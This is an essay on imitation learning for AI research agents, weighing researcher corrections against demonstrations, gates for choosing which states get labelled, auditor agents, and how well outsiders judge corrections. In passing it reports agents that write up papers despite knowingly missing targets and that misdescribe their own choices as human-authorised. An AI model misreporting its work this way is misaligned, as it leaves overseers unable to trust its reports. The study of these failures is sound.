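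The agents in *Into the Unknown* had plenty of opportunity to start again. Scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers, and nine agents attempted each one with no time limit and up to five relaunches. Lee and colleagues read 64 of the runs and found insufficient backtracking in 34, where the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement but then wrote up the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, developed a method that beat the baseline on one split of the data but lost to it when fitted to the full dataset. After many attempts to improve the method, the agent acknowledged that it had also missed its efficiency target and did worse on all three new materials, and then wrote the paper anyway.

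*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in two longer projects. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The papers' authors graded the results, and both were clear rejections. The agents made small reversals throughout, but they gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed approach afterwards. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the design, the agents added caveats to their claims. Both finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

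These experiments test whether agents recover by themselves, whereas μ depends on what a researcher could rescue after taking over. With no time limit in one study and thousands of dollars left in the other, a researcher could probably have saved at least some of the projects that the agents failed to restart. If so, corrections should be valuable in these cases, because the imitator lacks a skill that the researcher has and the project can still benefit from it. Measuring μ directly would require giving researchers the same damaged projects and seeing how much worse they do than with sound ones.

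Corrections that always call for a fresh start would instead teach the imitator to abandon approaches too soon. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes both rigid and excessively volatile research directions as common failures. Some agents keep documenting a clearly futile approach, while others switch after a few failed experiments without finding out why the experiments failed. As with the needless leak checks, the imitator also needs examples where the right answer is to continue with the current approach.

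### Researchers are less predictable than the theory's expert

The bounds behind C < R/μ, like DAgger's guarantee, depend on the researcher making consistent decisions. But a researcher might run the control first on Monday and the main experiment first on Thursday. Foster and colleagues find that, with whole demonstrations, the loss can shrink as slowly as 1/√n in this case, so halving it can take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. Even then, corrections bring no general advantage per project.

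Much of her variation may be harmless, though. The slowly shrinking term in their bound is proportional to σ, which measures how much the choices she might make at the same state differ in value. If she picks at random between equally good next steps, σ is zero and the loss again shrinks roughly as 1/n. σ is larger if she sometimes skips a check that would have saved a week. Li and Zhang prove their result only for an expert who never varies, so for real researchers the inequality is a rough guide to choosing between corrections and demonstrations.

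A team will probably employ several researchers, and they will disagree about which questions are worth studying as well as the order of experiments. One may think the probe question is worth two months, while another may think it was settled years ago. If the training program pools their labels, the model in effect learns to imitate one expert with inconsistent judgment. A demonstration at least follows one person's plan from beginning to end, whereas corrections from several people to the same project might combine one researcher's pilot study with an analysis that makes sense only for another's design. Having one researcher correct each project would avoid the worst of this, but corrections to different projects would still reflect the researchers' disagreements.

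Researchers also know things that never reach the project record. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) studies imitation from confounded demonstrations, in which something missing from the data affects the expert's behaviour. Suppose a colleague tells a researcher over lunch that a popular dataset is full of wrong labels, so she uses a smaller one. The record shows only her choice. The imitator could infer that she prefers smaller datasets, and further demonstrations might reinforce this.

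Corrections may reduce this problem a little. In her own projects, the researcher can rely on conversations, half-remembered runs and plans she never wrote down. When she reads a project that the imitator ran, she has to work mostly from the same record the imitator has. She still brings her general knowledge, including what she heard about the dataset. If her answer depends on that knowledge, the imitator can't learn why she gave it unless she writes down the reason.

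## Choosing which moments of a project a researcher sees

In the first round of the probe project, the researcher labelled all 500 states from ten rollouts, writing an answer for each. Few researchers could do that for projects that run for weeks. A team therefore needs a *gate*, a rule for choosing which states she labels. The gate affects how long the labelling takes. It also affects what the imitator can learn, because a kind of mistake that never gets a label stays uncorrected.

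### Random states and fixed checkpoints

The simplest gate picks states at random from a finished rollout. STAGGER, Li and Zhang's method, picks one state per rollout this way. Every state is equally likely to be picked, so the share of sampled states where the researcher disagrees is a fair estimate of the imitator's error rate on the states it reaches. The other gates favour some states, so a team can't estimate the error rate directly from their labels. But random sampling is wasteful, because a researcher who answers at five of the 50 states has only a one in ten chance of seeing the decision about the test split.

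Fixed checkpoints can come at the end of each stage of a project. *Position* (Emami, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reviews AI systems for science and describes a large class that lets people step in after phases such as the literature review, the choice of hypothesis and the experiments. In some of these systems, a scientist gives high-level feedback at each pause. In one, Denario, she can edit a phase's output before the next phase begins. The review covers the systems' designs, so it doesn't show how many mistakes the pauses catch. Checkpoints can also come at set times, like the several reviews a day in *Sci∏vot*.

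The researcher can plan her day around checkpoints, and she sees the work at a natural stopping point. But by then the imitator may have made a dozen decisions. She sees a mistake only through its effects, and her answer is about what to do now. In the probe project, she would write "rebuild the split", and the decision that produced the bad split would get no label.

### Stepping in at will

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, leave the timing to the expert. The imitator acts while she watches. When she thinks it has entered an unsafe state, she takes over, brings the system back to safety and returns control. Let P be the set of states she considers acceptable. The gate is

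g(s) = 1 if s is outside P, and 0 otherwise,

and only the decisions she makes while g = 1 join the dataset. She has full control during those stretches, so she sees the effect of each decision before making the next, which she can't do in basic DAgger.

Kelly and colleagues taught a car to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road, with human drivers as the experts. Each method started from 10,000 demonstrated labels and collected up to 10,000 more over five rounds. In tests on a real vehicle with simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy never collided or left the road. The DAgger policy collided once and left the road once, and the cloned policy collided once and left the road six times. These counts are too small to prove much, as they acknowledge, but HG-DAgger also learned faster and more steadily than the other two methods in simulation.

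They add that the method is unsuitable where the expert can't quickly recognise an unsafe situation and react to it. Speed matters less in research, because a project can wait for the researcher to react. But problems are harder to recognise than on a road, because a leaked test set is less obvious than a car heading for a ditch.

The labels therefore cover only the errors she notices, and some are much easier to notice than others. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020), people tend to take over when a robot has trouble entering a difficult part of a task, and to hand back control once it is through. In research, the equivalent signs of trouble are a script that keeps crashing or a score of zero, but a wrong result that looks like good news gives no such sign.

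Even when she notices an error, the labels show how to recover from it but not how to avoid it. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) proves that a learner trained only on takeovers can copy every recovery perfectly and still keep needing to recover. The paper reports a milder version of this problem in a small model car learning a right turn. The HG-DAgger policy stopped hitting things but steered jerkily, scoring 0.0217 on the paper's measure of jerkiness, compared with 0.0114 for a human driver.

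Their own method also learns from the decisions the expert lets pass, which it treats as good enough. It treats the last few decisions before she takes over as bad, and her own decisions as examples to copy. Jerkiness fell to 0.0135, although the car needed more expert labels before it stopped colliding (311 against 223).

This works only if a researcher's silence means approval. *Affective Computing for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2023) notes that people teaching robots give more positive than negative feedback, sometimes ignore mistakes, and may give less feedback as the session goes on. A researcher who says nothing at decision 12 may have checked the split and approved it, or skimmed past it. In simulations by Spencer and colleagues, an expert who seldom stepped in left the learner without useful feedback, and one whose standard varied between similar situations limited what it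 could learn. A research team could reduce the ambiguity by logging which files the researcher opened and counting silence as approval only for the parts of the project she read.

### Letting the imitator ask

Watching for trouble takes constant attention, which is a problem if one researcher supervises ten rollouts. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, have the robot request help when its state looks novel or risky. To measure novelty, they train several copies of the policy on different random resamples of the expert's data and see how much the copies' proposed actions vary. To measure risk, they train another network to estimate the chance that the robot will complete the task from here, and subtract that estimate from 1. The robot asks when

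Novelty(s) > δ or Risk(s, a) > β.

The team chooses the share of steps at which it can help, say 1%, and the program sets the thresholds δ and β, each at the level that 1% of the robot's earlier states exceeded. Once the person takes control, she keeps it until the robot's proposed action is close to hers and its estimated risk is below the median.

In a simulated task, threading a ring over a peg, the robot trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded by itself in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger and 24 for behaviour cloning. Without either the novelty or the risk measure, ThriftyDAgger's figure dropped to 49. Some of its lead over HG-DAgger may come from extra teaching, since the person supplied about 44 actions per successful training run, compared with 20 for HG-DAgger. In a second study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory game. With ThriftyDAgger,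 the robots completed more tasks per session than with HG-DAgger (9.2 against 5.1), and people made fewer corrective actions (179 against 198).

The risk measure is harder to apply to research. Hoque and colleagues train it on a signal for whether the ring is on the peg, and most research projects have no comparable signal. A team could use the researcher's verdicts on finished projects, but it would have few of them.

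Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, need no measure of success. They also drop the assumption that the learner can start again after a failure, which suits a project that can spend its budget only once. Their imitator keeps many candidate models of the expert, each with a weight that rises when the model predicts her choices well. At every decision it does the following:

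1. Rank the candidates by weight, and keep each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those above it. A smaller α keeps more candidates.
2. For each possible action, take the lowest probability that any remaining candidate gives it.
3. Act with those probabilities. They usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability of handing the decision to the expert.

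Suppose two candidates remain at decision 12 of the probe project. One gives a 90% chance that the researcher keeps paraphrases together and a 10% chance that she splits at random, while the other gives 60% and 40%. The imitator takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, so it keeps paraphrases together 60% of the time, splits at random 10% of the time, and asks the researcher the remaining 30% of the time. If a third candidate gives the random split no chance, the imitator can never choose it without asking.

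One theorem limits how much asking there can be. Let θ_t be the probability of asking at step t, A the number of possible actions, and w the starting weight of the candidate that describes the expert correctly. Then the expected value of θ_t³, summed over all time, is at most

A(24/w + 12)/α³.

Because the total is finite, questions must become rare, although they may never stop. If α is far below w, the correct candidate will very likely never be excluded. The paper's main result is that, as long as the correct candidate is not excluded, events that would be extremely unlikely with the expert in charge remain unlikely with the imitator in charge.

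In a toy simulation, the imitator took over restaurant recommendations for three fussy clients of a travel agency. It asked about 487 questions in 32,768 steps, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. Most steps involved no client, so it asked roughly one question per 25 real requests. The theorem about asking doesn't explain such a low rate, because its limit comes to about 2 × 10⁵⁰ with the simulation's values and equal starting weights for the half a million candidates.

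A team can't list half a million candidate models of a researcher, so in practice it would train a few copies of the imitator and compare them, as ThriftyDAgger does. Some evidence indicates that disagreement between copies signals danger. Kelly and colleagues measured this disagreement at the moments when human drivers took over, and used the later values to set a threshold. Simulated cars that started in states below the threshold had one-twelfth the collision rate of those that started above it.

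### When the imitator is confidently wrong

An imitator won't flag a problem it doesn't detect. If every copy was trained on the same twenty clean demonstrations, all of them may treat a 97% score as a reason to move on. Cohen and colleagues rule this out by assuming that one of the candidate models describes the expert correctly, but they concede that this is unrealistic in many settings.

Current agents also ask few questions unless required to. Emami and colleagues gave a GPT-5-mini agent ten research tasks, a tool for asking the user questions, and a prompt encouraging it to seek feedback. It asked only one question across all ten tasks. When a resource was missing, it tended to make an assumption and continue. When instructed to ask before every action, it asked 92 questions, but only 4% sought a correction. GPT-5-mini is a small model from 2025 that the team prompted but did not train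 to ask, so a stronger or specially trained imitator might do better.

One way around this problem is to have something other than the imitator flag possible trouble. *MatHarness* (Fei, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for materials research in which a separate auditor agent reviews the project after events such as a new scientific claim, contradictory evidence, heavy use of computation or an attempt to finish. The auditor can then refer a question to a person.

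In a study of copper-zinc surfaces, the draft paper's central claim was that the shape of the surface reversed the effect of a molecule called formate. The auditor pointed out that the two surfaces also carried different amounts of formate. New calculations with equal amounts on both surfaces overturned the claim. The research agent had expressed no doubt about the claim, so a gate based on its own uncertainty would probably have missed the error. But an auditor built on a similar model may miss some of the same errors as the imitator. With random sampling and fixed checkpoints, the researcher also sees states where no person or model has noticed a problem.

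### What people did in logged research runs

Three 2026 papers list every human input to a long run by AI research agents. The lists show when people stepped in and what they said, though none of the teams used the inputs to train an imitator.

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) gave one agent about ten weeks to design an image-recognition network. It tested roughly 100 hypotheses one at a time, and people intervened nine times. In one stretch of 29 hypotheses, only six helped, by an average of 0.17 percentage points. The agent kept adjusting settings until people gave it access to the literature and told it that it could change the code. When the project moved to a harder dataset, the agent carried over training choices that now hurt results, and it rechecked them only after a person told it to. Near the end, it wrote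 that it should switch to a fundamentally different approach, but then proposed another variation of its existing one.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) used Claude Code in *Pando* to search for better ways of predicting a model's decisions from its internal workings. Claude Code ran 78 experiments in 25.5 hours and received 22 human inputs. Fifteen of the inputs were about set-up and process, such as logging in, restarting the agent when its context filled up, and reminding it to record results. People supplied or confirmed code three times and restated a rule once.

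The other three were suggestions about research. After 21 experiments with small changes, the team told the agent to try more radical approaches, and it devised the first method to beat the best existing one in its main test. The team later asked for ground-breaking ideas, and the agent spent four and a half hours on work that only made performance worse. The third suggestion, to try a technique the agent had already considered and set aside, didn't help.

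Fei and colleagues sort human inputs into seven categories: initial specification, domain clarification, local correction, goal steering, method constraint, auditor escalation and termination decision. Their copper-zinc study took about two weeks and used 16 human inputs, none of them domain clarifications or termination decisions. Nine were approvals at forks in the project, which Fei and colleagues group with auditor escalations.

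The papers' categories don't quite separate research judgement from maintenance. Fei and colleagues, for example, count their one method constraint as a technical fix, but it was a rule for throwing out results where the simulated surface had rearranged itself, and it removed eight. Sorting the inputs by what an imitator could learn from them gives roughly this:

| Run | All inputs | Research judgement | Approvals | Tools, process and task instructions |
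|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safdar and Saadeldin | 9 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Zhong and colleagues | 22 | 3 | 0 | 19 |
| Fei and colleagues | 16 | 3 | 9 | 4 |

Only ten of the 47 inputs gave the agent a new research judgement. A training set should leave out the last column, or the imitator may learn that a researcher's usual next step is to restart a stalled program. The approvals are worth keeping because they show which proposals were sound. But none of the nine entries describes a refusal, and an imitator learns little from a person who approves everything.

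A researcher correcting the same projects for training would probably have found much more to change than the small numbers suggest. All three teams were studying how far agents could get with little help, and Safdar and Saadeldin deliberately left the choice of hypotheses, the code and the interpretation of results to their agents.

### The gates on the probe project

Suppose the researcher can answer at about five states of each rollout. In the first round, the imitator makes the random split at decision 12, and the leaked 97% appears at state 18. The gates would probably produce labels at these states:

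| Gate | States labelled in the first rollout |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | Any five, of which three or four come after the 97% appears |
| Checkpoints after each stage | 9, 17, 27, 41 and the finished project |
| Stepping in at will | 18 to about 22, if she notices the score |
| Novelty or risk | Early choices that varied between her demonstrations, such as which model to study |
| Disagreement between candidate models | The same early choices, and possibly 12 |

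Random sampling will almost certainly show the researcher the leaked score, but it will usually miss the split itself. The checkpoint at state 17 is well timed because the split is finished and no probe has been trained yet. But she has to open the splitting script to benefit from it, since she has no suspicious score to alert her to the problem.

If the researcher steps in at state 18, she rebuilds the split, retrains the probe and hands the project back. The imitator learns how to repair a leak, but gets no label at decision 12, where the split was made. Marking the last few decisions before her takeover as bad wouldn't necessarily help. Marking the last three would miss the split, and marking six would include it but also mark five decisions that may have been fine.

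ThriftyDAgger's rule would probably not call in the researcher at state 18, since the copies agree and a high score suggests that the project is going well. It is more likely to call her in the second round, when a broken script returns 50% at decision 33 and the project appears to be failing. The risk measure is thus more likely to catch errors that make results look worse than errors that make them look better. A rule based on disagreement between candidate models could prevent the random split if at least one serious candidate has learned why she keeps paraphrases together.

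Preventing the third round's mistake, launching 40 untested runs at once, requires a gate that operates during the project. A random sample of the finished rollout or the checkpoint at state 41 would produce a useful label, but only after the money was spent. A spending limit that pauses the project, like the one that calls the auditor in MatHarness, would show the researcher the plan before the runs started.

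No single gate catches all three mistakes, so a team would do well to combine them. The researcher could answer at two random states and at the checkpoints after the data, the first probe and the fine-tuning. She could also answer whenever the imitator asks or reaches a spending limit. If she keeps finding serious errors at the random states, the other gates are missing too many of them.

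## Whether researchers can correct projects they did not run

Every gate depends on the researcher being able to give a good answer when she is asked. The researcher in the probe project has run twenty similar projects, but she didn't choose the imitator's model, write its statements or watch its results come in. She has to work all of that out from the project record. If a team hires more people to label rollouts, most of them will know the subject less well than she does.

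The most direct evidence comes from *Sci∏vot*, the October 2026 benchmark that supplied the real mistakes used in the second and third rounds of the probe project.

### 248 corrected decisions

Sun and colleagues used about six months of records from 26 projects. AI agents did the work, and a senior researcher supervised each project from the first idea to the write-up. About four-fifths of the 248 cases come from applied mathematics, machine learning and robotics, and the rest come from biological imaging, materials and earth science. One project, on solving differential equations with neural networks, supplied 43 cases.

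Each case offers a choice between the plan the agent was about to follow and a corrected plan. The language model Grok 4.6 wrote the cases. It searched the project history for moments when a person had changed the agent's course, and found the last version of the project saved before each one. It then wrote both plans in the same layout and at similar length. For the corrected plan, it used the senior researcher's intervention and the project's later findings.

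Five models then answered each case a total of 120 times, under various conditions, and the team kept the cases on which the answers were divided. It made four exceptions after checking those cases against the project documents. The benchmark therefore leaves out most decisions that the models nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong.

Many cases involve more than one kind of error:

| Judgement | Cases | What the agent gets wrong |
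|---|---|---|
| Planning | 123 | Launches expensive runs before basic checks, or runs too small to settle anything |
| Focus | 122 | Tests some other claim, or improves a stand-in for what the project wants to know |
| Anomaly awareness | 88 | Accepts odd results that call for a search for bugs or bad measurements |
| Adapting | 65 | Sticks to a hypothesis or method after results have counted against it |
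| Evidence sufficiency | 47 | Announces success or failure too early |
| Repetition | 4 | Redoes work whose answer the project already has |

A corrector can't make these corrections by rule of thumb. Starting with a small pilot was right for the agent that planned 200 items in every cell of its grid. It would have been wrong in a reinforcement learning project where the agent wanted three training runs of 1,000 steps each, because runs that short could only reproduce an already known failure. The corrected plan was a single run of the full 8,000 steps.

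For the broken scorer from the second round, the benchmark's corrected plan is better than the answer the senior researcher gave at the time. A small language model had scored zero on 480 coding questions, and the agent wanted to switch to a larger one. The senior researcher told it to keep the small model and find suitable official tasks. Only a later audit found that the scoring program had skipped the step that extracts answers. The corrected plan includes repairing the scorer and a rule to stop whenever a whole group of questions scores zero. However, the faulty code was already in the record when the senior researcher answered, so anyone who checked it could have found the problem.

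Claude Opus 5 first chose the larger model because a project note had ruled out a scoring fault. When asked to reconsider, it changed its answer because it had accepted the note without checking it. When asked again, it went back to the larger model, arguing that the same scoring code had given normal scores to another set of questions. In fact, the two sets were scored by different code.

In the second worked case, the agent was fitting a cloth simulator with six physical parameters to recordings of real cloth. In every run it had set four of the parameters to zero and searched only the other two. All ten of its best fits lay in the same corner of the search range, a common sign that something is wrong with the range or the model. The agent proposed searching the same two parameters more finely. The senior researcher pointed out that the lack of published values for the other four was no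 reason to set them to zero, and asked the agent to fit all six and compare the result with the old fit.

The agent had chosen the zeros early on without being told to, and had repeated them until they looked like a rule. Opus defended them as a restriction that a human had authorised. When the five models could read the project record, they chose the corrected plan in only one of ten answers.

### How well outsiders recognised the corrections

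Thirteen PhD students and postdocs who had never worked on these projects answered the same 248 cases. They read the record through an interface, could ask an AI assistant to explain it, and made the final choice themselves. They picked the corrected plan in 182 cases (73.4%). The best model result with the record was 63.5%, from GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest effort setting. At medium effort Astra scored 59.5%, and the other four models scored between 29% and 39%.

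People can therefore often recognise a good correction in a project they did not run. They apparently didn't just defer to the assistant, since the default assistant, GPT-5.6 Terra, chose correctly only 29% of the time when it answered alone at medium effort.

The figure is less impressive as an estimate of how well outsiders would label rollouts, because participants chose between two options and could be right half the time by guessing. If they either knew the answer or guessed at random, they knew it in about 47% of cases, since 0.47 plus half of the remaining 0.53 is about 0.734. A researcher who writes a correction from scratch has no options to guess between, so she has to think of running the test script on the original model herself.

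The choice was also easier than it would have been at the time, at least in cases like the broken scorer, where the corrected plan drew on later discoveries. The agent's plan was wrong in every case, so a participant who worked out which plan continued the agent's notes and always chose the other would have scored close to 100%. Some participants may have done this to some degree, even without meaning to.

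For the same reason, the benchmark doesn't measure false alarms. When a gate picks states at random, many of the imitator's decisions are sound, and the right label is to carry on. An outsider who is too quick to suspect mistakes might do well on *Sci∏vot* and still add many needless changes of direction to a training set.

Other features of the test probably lowered the score. The filter removed many decisions that the models found easy, and people may find those easy too. Some of the 66 "wrong" answers may also have been reasonable. No second senior researcher judged the same cases, so the test cannot separate the effect of an outsider's ignorance of the project from ordinary disagreement between two experts. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments by the NeurIPS machine learning conference in which two committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the accept-or-reject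 decisions.

The score also isn't enough to plan staffing, because Sun and colleagues don't report how long the participants took, how many cases each one judged, or how often two people agreed. A team with thousands of states to label would need far more researcher time if each answer took half a day rather than ten minutes.

### A record that misleads its reader

Researchers who didn't run a project depend on its record, which includes the agent's own account of what it did and why. On average, the five models chose correctly 55.8% of the time when they saw only the two plans and 39.2% of the time when they also saw the record. All five did worse with the record, though Astra's drop was small enough to be due to chance.

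The mistaken explanations in the notes are one likely cause. Models may also prefer text like their own, which would favour the agent's plan over the corrected one, and long documents can lower accuracy even when they contain useful information. People should be less likely to prefer the agent's wording, but they can certainly read in a note that someone has already checked the scorer and believe it. Nobody asked the participants to answer without the record, so its effect on them is unknown.

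The record can also help. In one robotics project, the agent varied the stiffness of a soft surface 32-fold, but the depth the surface sank changed only from about 212 to 222 mm. The agent planned to change the number of springs. The corrected plan was to check first whether the simulation was responding to stiffness at all. The models chose the corrected plan in all ten answers with the record and in seven without it.

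The useful evidence in that case was a set of measurements, while the harmful part in the scorer case was an interpretation. So a team could show a researcher the question, the code and the results first, and the imitator's notes only after she has written down what she thinks is going on. No one has tested whether this would improve her corrections, but trying it would take little effort.

### Asking three researchers

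Another obvious precaution is to ask several people and take the majority answer. If each is right 73.4% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

0.734³ + 3 × 0.734² × 0.266 ≈ 0.825.

The three judgments are probably not independent, because all three people read the same record. Suppose the record is misleading in a quarter of cases, and only 20% of people choose correctly in those. To average 73.4% overall, people must be right 91.2% of the time in the other cases. A majority vote of three would then be right in 97.8% of the clear cases but only 10.4% of the misleading ones, or 76% overall. Using three people instead of one would raise overall accuracy by less than three percentage points and lower it in the misleading cases.

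Agreement would also be a poor guide to whether they are right. If their errors were independent, all three would agree in about 41% of cases and be right in 95% of those. In the example with misleading records, they would agree in about 70% of cases but be right in only 82% of those.

The five models often made the same errors. In 49 of the 248 cases, all five chose the wrong plan regardless of the order in which the plans were shown. If their errors had been independent, their individual accuracies would have produced at most 19 such cases. Three of the five models come from the same company, so errors might overlap less among people with different training. Before deciding how many researchers to ask, a team could measure the overlap among its own by having several of them judge the same hundred states.

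Voting is also easier between two plans than among corrections that three researchers have each written. One researcher might ask for a control, another for more data and a third for a different question, so no correction would have a majority.

### Saying what to do without doing it

Part of the difficulty arises no matter whose project it is, because in basic DAgger the expert never carries out the actions she recommends. In their robot-arm study, Laskey and colleagues tested how well people can give this kind of correction. Each of the ten students first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. Each then gave 40 more and, separately, corrected 40 of the robot's own runs by watching a half-speed video and marking with a mouse how the arm should have moved.

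The networks trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with about 40% for the networks trained on the same number of runs, two-thirds of which were corrected afterwards. The awkward recoveries described earlier probably explain some of the gap.

The labels were also poor. Five of the students controlled the arm themselves and then tried to reproduce their movements in the labelling interface. The correlation between their labels and their actual movements was 0.60 for turning the arm and 0.22 for extending it. They had just finished these runs, so unfamiliarity was not the cause.

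Research should suffer less from this. Marking the speed of a moving arm on a video is unnatural, whereas researchers regularly tell one another which experiment to run next. But people do sometimes recommend work to others that they would skip themselves, and a researcher who labels a rollout won't have to spend the week on the control experiment she asks for. The same check would work here. A researcher would run a project, wait until she had forgotten the details, and then say what should happen at several of its states.

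If labeling errors are random, collecting more labels will help. In a simulation in which 30% of the labels were random, Laskey and colleagues found that a flexible learner still reached the expert's level, though it needed more data. Consistent errors don't average out, because the imitator learns them too.

*Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay, 2021) presents MIND MELD, a method meant to remove each person's consistent errors from their corrections. In a driving simulator, 34 people gave steering corrections for twelve recorded runs in which a car was supposed to reach a large orange ball. A path-planning program supplied the correct steering at every moment. MIND MELD trained a neural network to describe each person's habits with a few numbers and to use those numbers to predict how far each correction was from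 the correct steering.

The adjustment improved the labels by 63% on a run left out of training. The numbers correlated with whether a person steered too much or too little (absolute correlation of 0.69) and too late or too early (0.70). Personality and driving experience did not reliably predict the numbers.

Researchers have habits of this kind, such as always asking for another control or letting a failing approach run a week too long. To adjust for them, a team would need cases where it already knows the right answer, such as decisions from finished projects. Schrum and colleagues note that their method assumes one best solution, so it would remove a defensible difference of taste as if it were an error. They had not yet trained a driver on the adjusted labels, so the experiment measured only the improvement in the labels.

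Even a corrector who makes no mistakes can fail to fix an imitator that starts badly. Laskey and colleagues prove this with a decision tree three moves deep. The learner can only learn "always go left" or "always go right", and it learns whichever move appears more often in its data. Left is the better rule. The expert starts by going left, but a quarter of the time she slips onto the right-hand side, where the best remaining moves are both to the right.

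If she slips in all three demonstrations, which has a 1 in 64 chance, the data contain six rights and three lefts, so the learner goes right. After that, every rollout ends up on the right-hand side, and each set of her correct answers contains one left and two rights. More corrections therefore never change the majority, but more demonstrations would, because she usually stays on the left.

A language model can learn to act differently in different places, so it wouldn't get stuck for this exact reason. The example still suggests that a team should check which branch of a problem its rollouts explore.

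### Whether expert guidance improves the work

Even good corrections are worth collecting only if they improve projects. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) reports a large experiment that found no benefit from researchers' ideas. Teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for training methods that reduce faults such as deception and sycophancy in small language models. The study collected 30 ideas from 28 people, each of whom had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had published on one of the faults.

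Thirty runs each started from one of these human ideas, and in thirty others the agents chose their own direction. Agents given a human idea had to implement it faithfully and try to improve it, but could drop it if something else clearly worked better. Both groups reached similar scores. Giving five agents working together five different human ideas made no difference either.

This is weak evidence against corrections, because the researchers gave input only once, before any experiment had run. They never saw a suspicious result or a wasted week, the kinds of problem a correction would address. The agents also had a score to improve and tried many methods per run, so a poor starting point did little harm. Both groups read the same survey of published methods, so Chen and colleagues say the comparison tests only whether it matters who sets the direction, not whether human ideas help. They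 add that the result may not hold for open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

It does suggest that a researcher's time is poorly spent on tasks that have a reliable score and where attempts take few resources, because the agents can probably find a good direction by themselves.

*RSI-Master* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested expert guidance in the middle of a run. Agents were training a small language model to solve problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, with a best score of 23.33%, when an expert reviewed the results so far and advised the agent that plans the experiments. The guided run reached 26.67% within 1.65 hours, while the original run, which continued without advice, stayed at 23.33% until the end of its twelve hours.

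The timing is much closer to that of a correction, but the gain was one more problem out of 30 in a single run, and a repeat without any advice might have gained as much by luck. A stronger result from the same system concerns its AI reviewers, which check the agents' conclusions against the experimental records and recommend next steps. When Du and colleagues removed them, the average score over seven benchmarks fell from 54.5 to 44.7. Criticism during a project can evidently help, but here it came from a model rather than a researcher.

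Human correction is therefore worthwhile only if it adds something that an AI reviewer doesn't. Kirgis and colleagues offer some evidence from their two six-day projects, in which they compared human experts' verdicts on the agents' papers with the agents' own reviews. The experts knew each question well because they had spent months writing a paper about it, but they had not run the agents' projects.

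The two kinds of reviewer found many of the same flaws. One expert complained that the main personality traits in a study of AI personas appeared "hand-picked", and the AI review used the same word. Another expert and the AI review both objected that the agent had tested a few signals and then concluded that no useful signal existed. But the experts singled out the fatal flaws, while the AI reviews listed them among many minor ones, and the agents then treated them all as about equally important. The AI reviews were also too lenient, mostly giving a weak reject where the experts gave a clear one.

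If that pattern holds, a researcher contributes most by saying which problem matters and what to do about it, and models could do most of the problem-finding. She could mark the one fault in an AI reviewer's list of twenty that requires redesigning the experiment. But two papers is a very small sample, and the experts graded finished work. Nobody tested whether their criticism on the second day would have saved either project. Both papers were also bad, so the comparison can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

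### Predicting which idea will work

Many corrections are predictions. A researcher who writes "drop this approach" is predicting that more work on it would fail. The evidence, which is mostly indirect, suggests that experts are not very good at such predictions.

The 30 ideas that Chen and colleagues collected can serve as a test, since each came from someone who thought it worth submitting. The ideas covered seven faults, and for three of those faults, no idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities. The scoring was strict, because a method got zero unless it improved every one of several benchmarks. The researchers also had no chance to revise their ideas after seeing a result, but a corrector is in much the same position when she proposes a new approach in writing and moves on to the next state.

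Before their experiments, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators who work on AI research, evaluation or policy to predict how the agents would perform. The collaborators knew the set-up but not the research questions. Ten of the twelve correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid. Nine of the eleven who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, but the agents completed all the engineering. Seven of eleven expected the agents to cherry-pick results, but the agents dropped attractive claims when the data contradicted them.

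These forecasts concern what agents do, not which scientific idea is right, and a corrector has to judge both. For example, if she wrongly expects the imitator to fail at engineering, she will spend her time checking code that works.

Some corrections require more forecasting than others. A researcher who says "Check whether the scorer extracts the answers" will learn within an hour whether the check was useful, and can be confident that it is worth an hour. "This question isn't worth two months" rests on a prediction that may never be tested, because a project that stops produces no further results. It would be reasonable to trust outsiders with the first kind of correction sooner than the second. Similarly, Astra was right in 72% of the cases about anomalies, but in only 55% to 56% of those about planning and focus.

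### When nothing exposes a wrong correction

In the scorer case, an audit eventually showed who had been right. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research often lacks such a check. They focus on what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

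Scientists have always had such tasks, and they usually recover from their misjudgements. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity led them to abandon the idea. The correction took decades, but the mistake did little harm in the meantime.

Alignment researchers want to know whether a very capable model would misbehave if it had the chance to do serious damage, but they can't safely give it that chance. Instead, they measure substitutes, such as answers to honesty tests or the output of a probe, and judge how well these predict what the model would do. If they are too optimistic, the first clear evidence may arrive after a developer has released the model.

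Combining the evidence takes judgement too. Ten papers may each support the claim that a model is safe, but if they all rely on the same theory of how models behave, an error in that theory undermines all of them. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a safety assessment could go badly wrong in this way even if every paper in it were correct on its own terms.

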